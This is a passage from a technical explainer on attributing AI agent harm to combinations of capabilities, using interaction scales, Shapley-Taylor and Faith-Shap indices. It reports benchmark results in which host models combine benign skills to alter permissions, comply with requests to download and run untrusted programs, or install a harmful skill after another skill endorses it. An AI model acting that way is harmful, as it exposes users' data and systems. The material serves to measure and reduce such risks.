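This conflict is unavoidable. If A multiplies the harm rate by a, B multiplies it by b, and the two together multiply it by ab, then

I = v(∅) × (a − 1) × (b − 1).

If two capabilities do not interact in ratios, their interaction in differences is zero only if one of them has no effect or there is no harm to multiply. So if both have an effect, they interact in differences, in ratios, or both. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting in itself, since it means only that both causes have an effect.

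*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two capabilities each increase harm, the two scales can disagree in only one direction. A combined effect that equals or exceeds the product of the separate effects always exceeds their sum, and one that equals or falls below their sum always falls below their product. Between the sum and the product, the interaction is positive in differences and negative in ratios. For example, if the harm rate with both capabilities were 9% instead of 10%, the interaction would be +3 percentage points in differences but 0.9 in ratios, where values below 1 are negative.

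An interaction can be positive when measured by differences and negative when measured by ratios. In a lung cancer study that VanderWeele and Knol discuss, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those only exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for those with both. The interaction is about +3 percentage points in differences, but 0.78 in ratios, where 1 means no interaction.

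The argument for using differences is that they measure the number of harmful runs prevented. Suppose a developer runs one agent with A and another without it, and can remove B from only one of them. In the example with rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, removing B prevents 8 harmful runs per 100 where A is present and 4 where it is absent. The ratio is five in both cases, so it doesn't help the developer choose between the agents. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a scarce drug, which should go to the group in which it cures more people. Differences also suit attribution because attribution divides up v(N) − v(∅), which is itself a difference.

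The argument for ratios is that some harms happen in stages. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it opens a malicious message and then acts on it, and each stage has a 10% chance. The harm rate is then 1%. If A raises the chance of opening the message to 20%, and B raises the chance of acting on it to 50%, the harm rate is 2% with A alone, 5% with B alone and 10% with both. Neither capability changes the other's effect on its own stage, so the ratio measure is right to show no interaction. The difference measure's +4 points (10 − 2 − 5 + 1) are also correct. In 10% of runs the agent would open the message only with A, and in 40% it would act on it only with B, so 4% of runs need both capabilities for harm to occur.

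Ratios may also transfer better to new settings. VanderWeele and Knol cite reviews of medical meta-analyses in which ratios varied less between studies than differences did, although they are unsure whether this reflects a real regularity or just weaker statistical tests. They recommend reporting both measures. The 2007 guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither model points to a particular biological mechanism. For an agent experiment, it is best to publish all four harm rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

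Some interactions remain whatever scale is used to measure harm. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add up. Pure synergy isn't removable, because under any increasing transformation f its interaction is f(1) − f(0), which is always positive. Pure redundancy isn't removable either, because its interaction is f(0) − f(1), which is always negative. The same is true when capability A increases harm with B off but reduces it with B on. The choice of scale therefore matters less for a harm like data theft, which is close to all-or-nothing, than for one that every configuration causes at some moderate rate.

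### SCR-Bench: skills that act on the same target

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with all four configurations on nine host models. The players were skills, installable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The paper's benchmark, SCR-Bench, includes a "capability-flow" test with 150 cases. Each pairs a read-only skill that finds things (A) with a skill that changes things (B), in areas such as access permissions, device control and network settings. The agents worked in a simulated environment, and a run counted as harmful only if it changed the environment's state. Each host model attempted each case five times per configuration, which gave 750 runs per model in each configuration.

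The pair interactions below use the neutral prompt, which described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to combine the skills. The harm rate was 0% for every host model when the agent had neither skill and when it had only A.

| Host model | B alone (%) | A and B (%) | Pair interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 91.5 | +90.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | +73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 48.1 | +46.5 |
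| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 | 30.0 | +28.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 | 26.4 | +25.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 | 25.5 | +24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

The two negative results are too small to count as evidence of redundancy. For Opus 4.5, 1.2% of 750 runs is nine runs, which could have come from as few as two of the 150 cases. The ratio measure is undefined for every host model because it divides by the rate for A alone, which is zero.

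The large positive results are partly due to how the benchmark defines harm. A run counted as harmful only if A found a specific target and B then acted on that same target. An agent without A can't meet this condition, however much damage it does with B. Suppose B alone made some harmful change in 20% of runs, and A and B together did so in 50%, always on a target that A had found. The interaction would be +30 points if every harmful change counted, but +50 under the benchmark's rule. Xie and colleagues do not explain how B alone scored above zero under this rule.

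The single-skill rates are so low that the pair interaction nearly equals the harm rate with both skills. It measures how often a host model links the two skills in a harmful way, and does not test whether the harm required both. But the rule was the same for every host model, so it can't explain the very large differences between them.

Failing to notice that the skills could be combined probably doesn't explain the Claude models' low rates. When Xie and colleagues used a version of the prompt that told the agent to use both skills to find a target and act on it, the harm rate rose from 30.0% to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but only from 0% to 0.7% for Opus 4.5.

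### SkillReact: possible combinations and actual behaviour

SCR-Bench used pairs of skills built to be dangerous together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for such pairs among skills already published. Its system, SkillReact, scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. It searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations.

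Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination of capabilities by themselves. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of the pairs, the two skills together contained at least one forbidden combination. The most common was reading files and sending data out, which appeared in 72% of the pairs with a forbidden combination.

The scanner's value function is 1 if a set of skills contains a forbidden combination and 0 otherwise, so two skills that pass separately and fail together always have an interaction of +1, or pure synergy. But this function measures only whether the scanner finds the capabilities needed for harm, and the scanner often misidentifies what a skill can do. For example, it can mistake a mention of networking in a skill's documentation for the ability to use a network.

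To estimate how many flags were real, Wang and colleagues had a person check 200 of them, each consisting of one pair and one forbidden combination. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of flags were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. If the same share applied to whole pairs, about 4% of the pairs that looked safe would be risky, which is over 8,000 pairs that checking skills one at a time would miss.

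The 18.2% figure depends on a single reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. In all 159 cases where the models agreed, the reviewer reached the same verdict. The models may have been right every time, but the reviewer may also have deferred to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend adding a second reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the models' verdicts.

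They also tested whether a flagged pair made harmful behaviour more likely. They gave six host models the same explicit request to download and run an untrusted program, and varied only which skills were installed. Each model answered three times per configuration.

| Installed skills | Complied | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| First skill of the flagged pair | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Second skill of the flagged pair | 11 of 18 | 61% |
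| Both skills of the flagged pair | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 | 67% |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed. Yet the pair interaction is (11 − 12 − 11 + 17)/18 = +5/18, or about +28 points, which would usually be called synergy. It is positive only because each skill alone reduced compliance and the two together reduced it no further than the second skill did alone. The stricter test from VanderWeele and Knol gives (11 − 12 − 11)/18, which is well below zero, so there is no evidence that any answer needed both skills. The sample is also small, and the interaction would have a standard error of about 20 points even if all the answers were independent.

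This result does not contradict SCR-Bench. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the host models agreed in writing to a harmful request. The models had no working tools in any configuration, so installing a skill added text to the prompt without changing what the model could do. The request asked for the harmful action directly, so a model could comply without any skill. SCR-Bench's definition of harm, however, excluded almost everything an agent could do without both skills. With nothing installed, the harm rate was 94% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 0% in SCR-Bench, mostly because they defined harm differently.

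### The host model as an unlisted player

In both studies, the host model had a large effect on the harm rate. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same explicit request with working tools, nine times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program all nine times. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command eight times and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

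The host model can be a third player, M. In an example using SCR-Bench's data, M is "off" when the host model is Opus 4.5 and "on" when it is DeepSeek-V4. The three-way interaction is the interaction of A and B with M on minus their interaction with M off, or 90.0 − (−1.2) = 91.2 points. The harm rate with all three on is 91.5%, so the three-way interaction accounts for nearly all of the harm. A study that used only DeepSeek-V4 would attribute the same harm to the two skills, because a player that never changes receives no share.

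Replacing the host model would then prevent about as much harm as removing either skill. But unlike the other players, the host model has no natural "off" state, because an agent can't run without one. The 91.2 points measure the effect of replacing one particular model with another, and a different pair of models would give a different number.

Whether to list the host model as a player depends on what the developer can change. Berrington de González and Cox distinguish primary factors, which an experimenter could have set differently, from intrinsic factors, which define the individuals in a study. When a treatment interacts with an intrinsic factor, they advise looking at each group separately, because the average may be meaningless. In one of their examples, men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the Parkinson's disease risk of men who drank none, but there was no evidence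 of a lower risk among women who drank coffee.

For a developer committed to one host model, that model is an intrinsic factor, and only the pair interaction measured on it matters. The average interaction over the nine models in SCR-Bench is +32.3 points, which would badly mislead a developer using DeepSeek-V4 or Opus 4.5. A developer who can choose between host models should treat the model as a primary factor and include it in the experiment.

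A host model that is safe with one combination may not be safe with others. In another part of SCR-Bench, Xie and colleagues tested whether agents would install a harmful skill, with and without an endorsement from a skill that appeared to do security reviews. Opus 4.5, which had the lowest pair interaction in the capability-flow test, installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials with the endorsement and in none of 401 without it. Opus 4.6 installed it in 101 of 401 trials with the endorsement and in none without it.

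## The Shapley-Taylor index

At any chosen order, the entries of the Shapley-Taylor index add up to the measured harm. The older Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices lack this property, and their problems explain much of the newer index's design.

### The older interaction indices

Guillermo Owen probably made the first attempt at an interaction index in 1972, but only for pairs, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger sets, and Marc Roubens proposed a version based on the Banzhaf value. Roubens and Grabisch (1999) then derived both indices from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*.

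Both indices average a set's discrete derivative over every coalition T that contains no member of the set. They differ only in the weights. For a set S among n players,

Shapley interaction index: I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T)

Banzhaf interaction index: I(S) = Σ [ 1 / 2^(n − |S|) ] × Δ_S v(T)

When S is a single player, these are the ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values. The Shapley weights come from random orders of the players, as before, except that the members of S are merged into one player. T is the set of players that come before the merged player.

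Linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom do not determine these weights. (The dummy axiom covers a capability that adds the same harm to every coalition. It gets exactly that harm, and every larger set it belongs to gets 0.) Roubens and Grabisch therefore added a recursive axiom. For any player j in S,

I(S) = I(S without j, when j is always on) − I(S without j, when j is always off).

In the data-theft example, let S consist of reading private data (P) and sending data out (O). If P is always on, theft needs both O and untrusted text (U), so O's Shapley value is 1/2. If P is always off, nothing can leak, so O's value is 0. The interaction of P and O is the difference, 1/2. The same step derives the interactions of triples from those of pairs, so the values for single players determine the interactions of all larger sets.

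Fujimoto and colleagues thought this axiom technical and "tailor-made" for the result. They replaced it with an axiom about partnerships, which is easier to interpret. A partnership is a set of players who change nothing unless all of them are present. Its interaction must equal the value it would have as one merged player. In the data-theft example, P and O are a partnership. If they are merged, the merged player and U share the harm equally, so the interaction of P and O is again 1/2.

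At order 2, the Shapley interaction index gives 1/3 to each capability and 1/2 to each pair. The values for single capabilities sum to 1 and the pair values sum to 1.5, so the total is 2.5 for a harm of 1. The values for single capabilities are the Shapley values, which already sum to the full harm, so the index could be efficient only if the pair values summed to zero. The overcount also grows with the number of capabilities the harm needs. If it needs all n, the pair values sum to n/2, which is 3 for six capabilities.

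Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose an agent can identify an anonymous patient by matching any two of three databases. With the third database off, a pair's derivative is 1. With it on, the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either database in the pair is then enough. The average is 0 for every pair, although no database does any harm by itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, suggest reporting a pair's interaction separately for each number of other players present, which here gives +1 with the third database off and −1 with it on.

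*Det-MASO* (2026) still uses the older index, computing it exactly for pairs in a team of agents that jointly generate signals for an investment portfolio. A positive value means that two agents add more together than separately, on average over the possible teams. Efficiency matters less for measuring this interaction than for attribution.

One fix is to subtract half of each pair's entry from the entry of each of its two members. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes a general version, the n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg. In the data-theft example, each single capability's entry becomes 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the entries now sum to the correct total, −1/2 + 3/2 = 1. But a reader would probably take the negative entries to mean that each capability prevents some harm, when none does in any configuration.

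### Definition by random orders

Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Ashish Agarwal proposed a different solution in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. The analyst first chooses a top order, k, and then calculates as follows:

1. Put all n players in a random order.
2. For each set S with fewer than k players, record its derivative at the empty coalition, Δ_S v(∅).
3. For each set S with exactly k players, record Δ_S v(T), where T contains the players that come before every member of S.
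4. Average the recorded numbers over all n! orders.

Step 2 gives the same number in every order, so the entries below the top order are simply Harsanyi dividends. Only the top order involves any averaging, and it has a closed form:

ST(S) = Δ_S v(∅), if |S| < k;

ST(S) = (k/n) × Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), if |S| = k,

where the sum runs over all coalitions T outside S, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| players from n − 1. With k = 1 the result is the Shapley value. With k = n it is the full list of dividends.

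In the data-theft example at k = 2, P gets v({P}) − v(∅) = 0, and U and O also get 0. The derivative of the pair P and O is 1 if U comes before both and 0 otherwise. U comes first in two of the six orders, so the pair gets 1/3. The closed form gives the same value, (2/3) × (0/1 + 1/2) = 1/3. The other two pairs also get 1/3, so the three pairs add up to 1. At k = 3, the singles and pairs get their dividends, which are all 0, and the triple gets 1.

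The older index gives 1/2 instead of 1/3 because it glues the pair into a single player. U comes before a glued pair in half of the possible orders, but before two separate players in only a third.

| Index | Each single | Each pair | Triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction, order 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | – | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction, order 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | – | 2.25 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
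| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their index with a similar example, in which three features contribute 1 each and all three together contribute a further c. They expect an order-2 explanation to give 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair, and theirs does. The repaired older index gives c/2 to each pair and 1 − c/6 to each feature, which turns negative once c exceeds 6. (The paper has 1 − c/3, but its own definition leads to 1 − c/6.)

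They also tried the index on three machine-learning models, though not on agents. One model scored the sentiment of film reviews. In a sentence saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", one pair of words accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score, as one would expect of a negation. Such results are plausible, but there is no known correct answer to check them against.

### The five axioms

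The index satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms of the older indices, as well as efficiency. The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, is new. It requires that, in the unanimity game for a set R, the index is 0 for every proper subset of R with fewer than k players.

This keeps larger interactions out of the lower-order entries. If a harm needs three capabilities, an order-2 report cannot assign any of it to a single capability, because no single capability causes any of it alone. Sets of exactly k players are exempt because efficiency requires the entries to sum to the total harm.

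Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that no other index satisfies all five axioms. The argument resembles the one for the Shapley value. In the unanimity game for a set R of r players, the dummy axiom gives 0 to every set that includes a player outside R. If r is less than k, interaction distribution gives 0 to every proper subset of R, so by efficiency R itself gets 1. If r is at least k, that axiom leaves only the subsets of R with exactly k players. Symmetry makes their entries equal, and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each gets 1/C(r, k). Linearity extends the result to every game.

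This also shows how the index treats a real agent, whose harm is a weighted sum of unanimity games. At k = 2, each pair gets its own dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it. The share is 1/3 for a set of three, 1/6 for four and 1/45 for ten.

In the invented figures used earlier for Willison and Ayzenberg's disagreement over Meta's rule, the dividends were 0.4 for the pair of untrusted input (U) and changes of state (O), and 0.6 for the triple that adds access to sensitive systems (P). Shapley-Taylor at k = 2 splits the triple's 0.6 equally among its three pairs, so {U, O} gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and each of the other pairs gets 0.2. Reading the 0.6 for {U, O} as the harm that U and O cause without P would overstate Willison's case by half.

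### The Taylor series

A Taylor series approximates a function at one point from its derivatives at another. When the series stops early, a remainder term makes up the difference. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley-Taylor index has the same structure.

Suppose an experimenter switches each capability on independently with probability x, and let g(x) be the expected harm. Then g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N). For k = 2, Taylor's theorem says that

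g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + ∫ (1 − x) g″(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

The term g′(0) is the sum of the entries for single players, and the integral (the remainder) is the sum of the entries for pairs. In the data-theft example, all three capabilities must be on, so g(x) = x³. Then g′(0) = 0 and the integral of (1 − x) × 6x is 1, so the index assigns all of the harm to the three pairs.

The factor 1 − x is largest when few capabilities are on, so the top-order entries give more weight to agents with few capabilities. For a pair in an agent with ten capabilities, the derivative has a weight of 1/5 when the other eight are off and 1/45 when they are all on. The Shapley interaction index would give each a weight of 1/9. This is a drawback for a developer whose deployed agent has nearly everything switched on.

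### Entries below the top order

For sets smaller than the top order, the index measures each set of capabilities with all others off. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar object to this in *Faith-Shap* because, unlike Shapley values, these entries ignore the set's effect when other capabilities are on.

Their example is a task that needs at least two people. Each of 11 people contributes 1 unit, and each pair on the team loses p units to friction. One person alone produces nothing, so each individual's entry is 0. If p = 0.2, the full team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, so the pair entries must also add up to 0. By symmetry each of them is 0, even though a team of five would produce 3 units. If p = 0.1, the full team produces 5.5 units and each pair gets +0.1, although friction between two people lowers output. The positive sign is partly justified, because two people produce 1.9 units where one produces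 none. But an order-2 report gives each pair only one number, which here combines the benefit of a second person with the friction.

Safeguards have the same problem. With the earlier scanner, which blocks nine out of ten data thefts, the dividend is 1 for {P, U, O} and −0.9 for all four capabilities together. At k = 2 the scanner's own entry is 0, because it has nothing to block when added to a bare agent. Its benefit appears as −0.15 in each of its three pairs, and it also lowers the other three pairs from 0.33 to 0.18. A developer who read only the single entries would conclude that the scanner does nothing, even though its Shapley value is −0.225.

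The scanner's entry of 0 correctly measures how much harm the scanner adds to an agent with no other capabilities. Few developers need to know that, and a different starting configuration would give different entries.

### Entries at the top order

The more serious complaint for agent harm is that the top order absorbs every larger interaction. At k = 2 the data theft appears as three pair effects of 1/3, although an agent with only two of the capabilities can't steal anything. Quite different agents can also get the same report. The table compares three agents with three capabilities each. Each agent is harmless with one capability on and causes harm in every run with all three on, so at k = 2 every single-capability entry is 0.

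| Agent | Harm with two capabilities on | Shapley interaction, each pair | Shapley-Taylor k = 2, each pair | Shapley-Taylor k = 3, each pair | Shapley-Taylor k = 3, triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs all three | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Each pair causes harm in a different third of runs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Any two are enough | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −2 |

Switching off one capability removes all the harm from the first agent, two thirds from the second and none from the third. At k = 2, the Shapley-Taylor entries are the same for all three agents. The older index's entries differ, because they don't have to add up to 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the question of which of two attribution methods is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. Here, a developer who insists on the efficiency axiom and stops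 at pairs loses the information needed to choose a fix.

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order entries mix interactions of different sizes, and say that a higher k reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. For ten capabilities, going from k = 2 to k = 3 raises the number of entries from 55 to 175. A developer who has run a full factorial experiment has already tested every configuration, so the higher k requires no extra runs. For a harm like the lethal trifecta, which combines three capabilities, k should therefore be at least 3.

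Even k = 3 may be too low. In the earlier agent with two outgoing channels, email (E) and web requests (W), the four capabilities together had a dividend of −1. Shapley-Taylor at k = 3 divides this equally among the four triples. The two triples that can steal data fall from 1 to 3/4 each, and {P, E, W} and {U, E, W} get −1/4 each. These negative values make the last two triples look protective, although neither has any effect without the fourth capability. Setting k = 4 or treating the two channels as one player removes these two entries.

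Another way to judge an order-2 report is to add up the entries for the capabilities that are on and their pairs, then compare the sum with the measured value. For an agent with only P and O, the Shapley-Taylor entries predict a theft rate of 0 + 0 + 1/3, but the true rate is 0. In the 11-person example, Tsai and colleagues found that such predictions were exact only for teams of 0, 1 and 11 people. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes the index as efficient but not faithful. Tsai and colleagues' own index is also efficient, but its entries are fitted by least squares to bring the predictions as close as possible to the measured values across all coalitions.

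## The Faith-Shap index

In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar define an index whose entries are chosen so that their sums predict the measured harm across all coalitions as closely as possible.

### The regression

The analyst chooses a top order, k. The index then consists of the numbers F(T), one for each set T of at most k players, that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ F(T) ]².

The outer sum runs over all coalitions S, and the inner sum runs over the subsets T of S with at most k players, including the empty set. A perfect match is usually impossible. For example, with ten capabilities and k = 2, 56 numbers have to fit 1,024 harm rates.

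The weight μ(S) determines how much an error on S matters:

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ], if S is neither ∅ nor N;

μ(∅) = μ(N) = ∞.

An infinite weight allows no error, so F(∅) must equal v(∅), and all the entries must add up to v(N). The entries for the non-empty sets therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is the efficiency property.

The finite weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten capabilities, an error on a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as an error on a coalition of five. This weighting suits a developer who wants to know what happens when a full agent loses one capability, but it is less suitable for one who plans to deploy about half of the capabilities.

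### The uniqueness theorem

Tsai and colleagues consider every index that solves a regression of this kind, with positive weights that are finite except possibly at ∅ and N. They prove that exactly one of these indices satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the dummy axiom (here, that if a capability never changes the harm, every set containing it scores 0). Every such index is linear in v. Symmetry requires the weights to depend only on coalition size, and efficiency requires infinite weights at ∅ and N. The dummy axiom then rules out all weights except those above.

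The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies the same four axioms, plus a fifth, interaction distribution, which keeps large interactions out of the lower-order entries. Faith-Shap drops this fifth axiom. Tsai and colleagues argue that it is less natural than Shapley's original axioms, and they blame it for the Shapley-Taylor index's weaknesses both at and below the top order. They replace it with faithfulness because the Shapley value already has this property, being the best-fitting set of single-player numbers under the same weights.

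This argument is reasonable, but faithfulness is also an extra requirement, and it doesn't single out one index until someone fixes the weights and the other axioms. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved that the pair entries of the older Shapley interaction index also solve a weighted least-squares problem, with different weights. Gevaert and Saeys warn more generally that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice.

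### The formulas

The regression has an exact solution in terms of the Harsanyi dividends, d:

F(S) = d(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] × C(k, |S|) × Σ [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] × d(T),

where S is non-empty and the sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have more than k members. The first term is the set's own dividend. The rest is a correction for interactions that are too large to have their own entry.

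At k = 1, the factor in front of d(T) is 1/2 × C(|T| − 1, 1) / C(|T|, 2), which simplifies to 1/|T|. The members of each set therefore share its dividend equally, which gives the Shapley value.

At k = 2, the formula also becomes simple. The dividend of a set T with t members, where t is at least 3, contributes

- 6 / [t(t + 1)] × d(T) to each pair inside T, and
- −2(t − 2) / [t(t + 1)] × d(T) to each single member of T.

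The second coefficient is always negative. Any positive interaction too large for the report therefore lowers the single entries of the capabilities involved.

For sets of exactly k players, there is an equivalent formula that averages discrete derivatives:

F(S) = [ (2k − 1)! / ((k − 1)!)² ] × Σ [ (k + |T| − 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + k − 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T),

where T runs over all coalitions outside S. For a pair in an agent with ten capabilities, the derivative has a weight of 3/55 when the other eight are all off, and the same when they are all on. (The Shapley-Taylor weights are 1/5 and 1/45.) About 70% of the weight goes to coalitions in which two to six of the other eight are on. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues point out that nobody has found a formula of this kind for the entries below the top order, which makes those harder to interpret.

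### Data theft at order 2

In the data-theft example, the three capabilities are interchangeable, so each single capability gets the same number, a, and each pair gets the same number, b. With three players, the six finite weights are all equal. F(∅) is 0, and the constraint at N is 3a + 3b = 1.

For an agent with one capability the prediction is a, and for an agent with two it is 2a + b. The true harm is 0 in both cases, so the regression minimises

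3a² + 3(2a + b)².

Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)². This is smallest at a = −1/6, halfway between 0 and −1/3, which gives b = 1/2. The total is 3 × (−1/6) + 3 × 1/2 = 1, as efficiency requires. The Shapley-Taylor entries for the same example are 0 and 1/3.

The n-Shapley values are also −1/6 and 1/2 here, and with three capabilities the two indices always agree at order 2. They can differ with four. If a harm needs all four capabilities, Faith-Shap gives −0.2 to each single capability and 0.3 to each pair, while the n-Shapley values are −0.25 and 1/3.

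### Why harmful capabilities get negative numbers

Reading private data (P) does not lower the harm in any coalition, yet its Faith-Shap entry is −1/6. An order-2 report has no entry for the triple, so the pair entries have to account for the theft. As a result, the Shapley-Taylor prediction for an agent with two capabilities is too high by 1/3. Faith-Shap reduces that error to 1/6 by offsetting larger pair entries with negative single entries. But the regression doesn't require predictions to be non-negative, so it gives an impossible theft rate of −1/6 for an agent with one capability.

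The −1/6 is therefore a coefficient from a fit, and it is meaningful only when added to the other entries. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that a capability's Shapley value equals its single entry plus an equal share of the entry for every larger combination that includes it. For P this is −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3. P's single entry is negative because its shares of the pair entries add up to 1/2, which is more than its whole contribution of 1/3.

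A developer who read −1/6 as "protective" might leave P switched on for safety. A developer could also mistake a protective component for a harmful one. For the agent with a scanner that blocks nine thefts out of ten, the dividends are 1 for the three theft capabilities together and −0.9 for all four players. At k = 2, the scanner's single entry is −0.9 × (−0.2) = +0.18, and P's is −1/6 + 0.18 ≈ +0.01. Anyone who went by the single entries would remove the scanner first. Its benefit appears in the pair entries, which each include a contribution of −0.27 from the four-player dividend when the scanner is in the pair.

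To tell whether a capability protects against harm, one should compare the measured harm rates with and without it. If v(S ∪ {i}) is never below v(S), capability i never lowers the harm rate, whatever the sign of its entry.

### Fit error as a check

Two different agents can also have identical Faith-Shap reports. If any two of an agent's three capabilities are enough for harm, the dividend is 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. At k = 2, each pair gets 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 and each single gets 1/3. The earlier agent with three separate harms, where v(S) = |S|/3, has the same entries, although the two agents need different fixes.

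The two agents differ in their prediction errors, so a report that omits these errors is not safe to use. Every prediction is exact for the agent with separate harms. For the other agent, the report predicts 1/3 with one capability on, where the true value is 0, and 2/3 with two on, where the true value is 1.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) summarise the errors as a weighted R² in *shapiq*, a software package for computing interaction indices. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the report predicts no better than the average harm would. They use the Faith-Shap weights but give ∅ and N a weight of 1 instead of infinity, which makes all eight weights equal in the data-theft example.

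| Order | Each single | Each pair | Triple | Predicted harm, one capability | Predicted harm, two capabilities | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1/3 | – | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0.81 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values do worse than a constant guess. At order 2, Faith-Shap reaches an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the Shapley-Taylor entries. If the harm needed four capabilities instead of three, Faith-Shap's R² at order 2 would fall to 0.40.

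A report can have an R² of 0.81, which may sound good, even when it attributes a pure three-way harm to pairs. It is better to also publish the largest error, the coalition where it occurs, and the error for each configuration the developer might deploy. Some error is noise. If each harm rate comes from 100 runs, its standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points, so a misfit of that size is weak evidence of a missing interaction.

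If the fit errors are all zero, the entries must equal the Harsanyi dividends, because only one set of numbers can reproduce v exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values are all equal when there are no interactions above the chosen order. The choice between these indices therefore matters only when the report leaves out higher-order interactions, and the fit error measures how much it leaves out.

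### Choosing the order

In the table, the entry for a single capability goes from 1/3 to −1/6 to 0 as the order rises, although the agent and the data stay the same. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues count this as a disadvantage because it makes reports of different orders harder to compare. A Shapley-Taylor entry below the top order, by contrast, stays the same however far the order rises. The Faith-Shap entries change because an interaction no longer distorts the entries for smaller sets once it gets its own entry. A large change suggests that the lower order was too low.

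A low-order fit is most useful when there are many capabilities and the developer wants to estimate the harm of various configurations. The report is then much shorter than the full list of dividends, and if the errors are small, it loses little accuracy. For a harm like data theft, the order-3 report is more accurate than the order-2 report and easier to read. It has one non-zero entry, while the order-2 report has six, three of which are negative.

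*PolySHAP* extends the index to any chosen list of interactions, so an analyst need not raise the order for every set. An analyst who suspects the trifecta can fit all the singles and pairs of a ten-capability agent plus the one triple {P, U, O}, which takes 56 entries instead of the 175 at order 3. If the data-theft pattern holds, the fit is exact. If the analyst has picked the wrong triple, the fit error will show that a set is missing, but not which one.

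### Comparisons with other indices

Tsai and colleagues' main evidence comes from constructed games, including the 11-person task described earlier. Each person contributes 1 unit, and in the version where friction subtracts 0.2 units for each pair, Faith-Shap assigns 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair. For a team of five, it predicts about 2.8 of the true 3 units, whereas Shapley-Taylor predicts 0.

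In a second game, 11 relatives each decide whether to run a wind turbine. The price per turbine falls as the family builds more, but a relative who acts alone can use one the family already owns. Faith-Shap gives each pair an interaction value of +0.07, which is consistent with the bulk discount. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29 because it assigns each individual relative a value of 3, the profit from acting alone with the turbine the family already owns.

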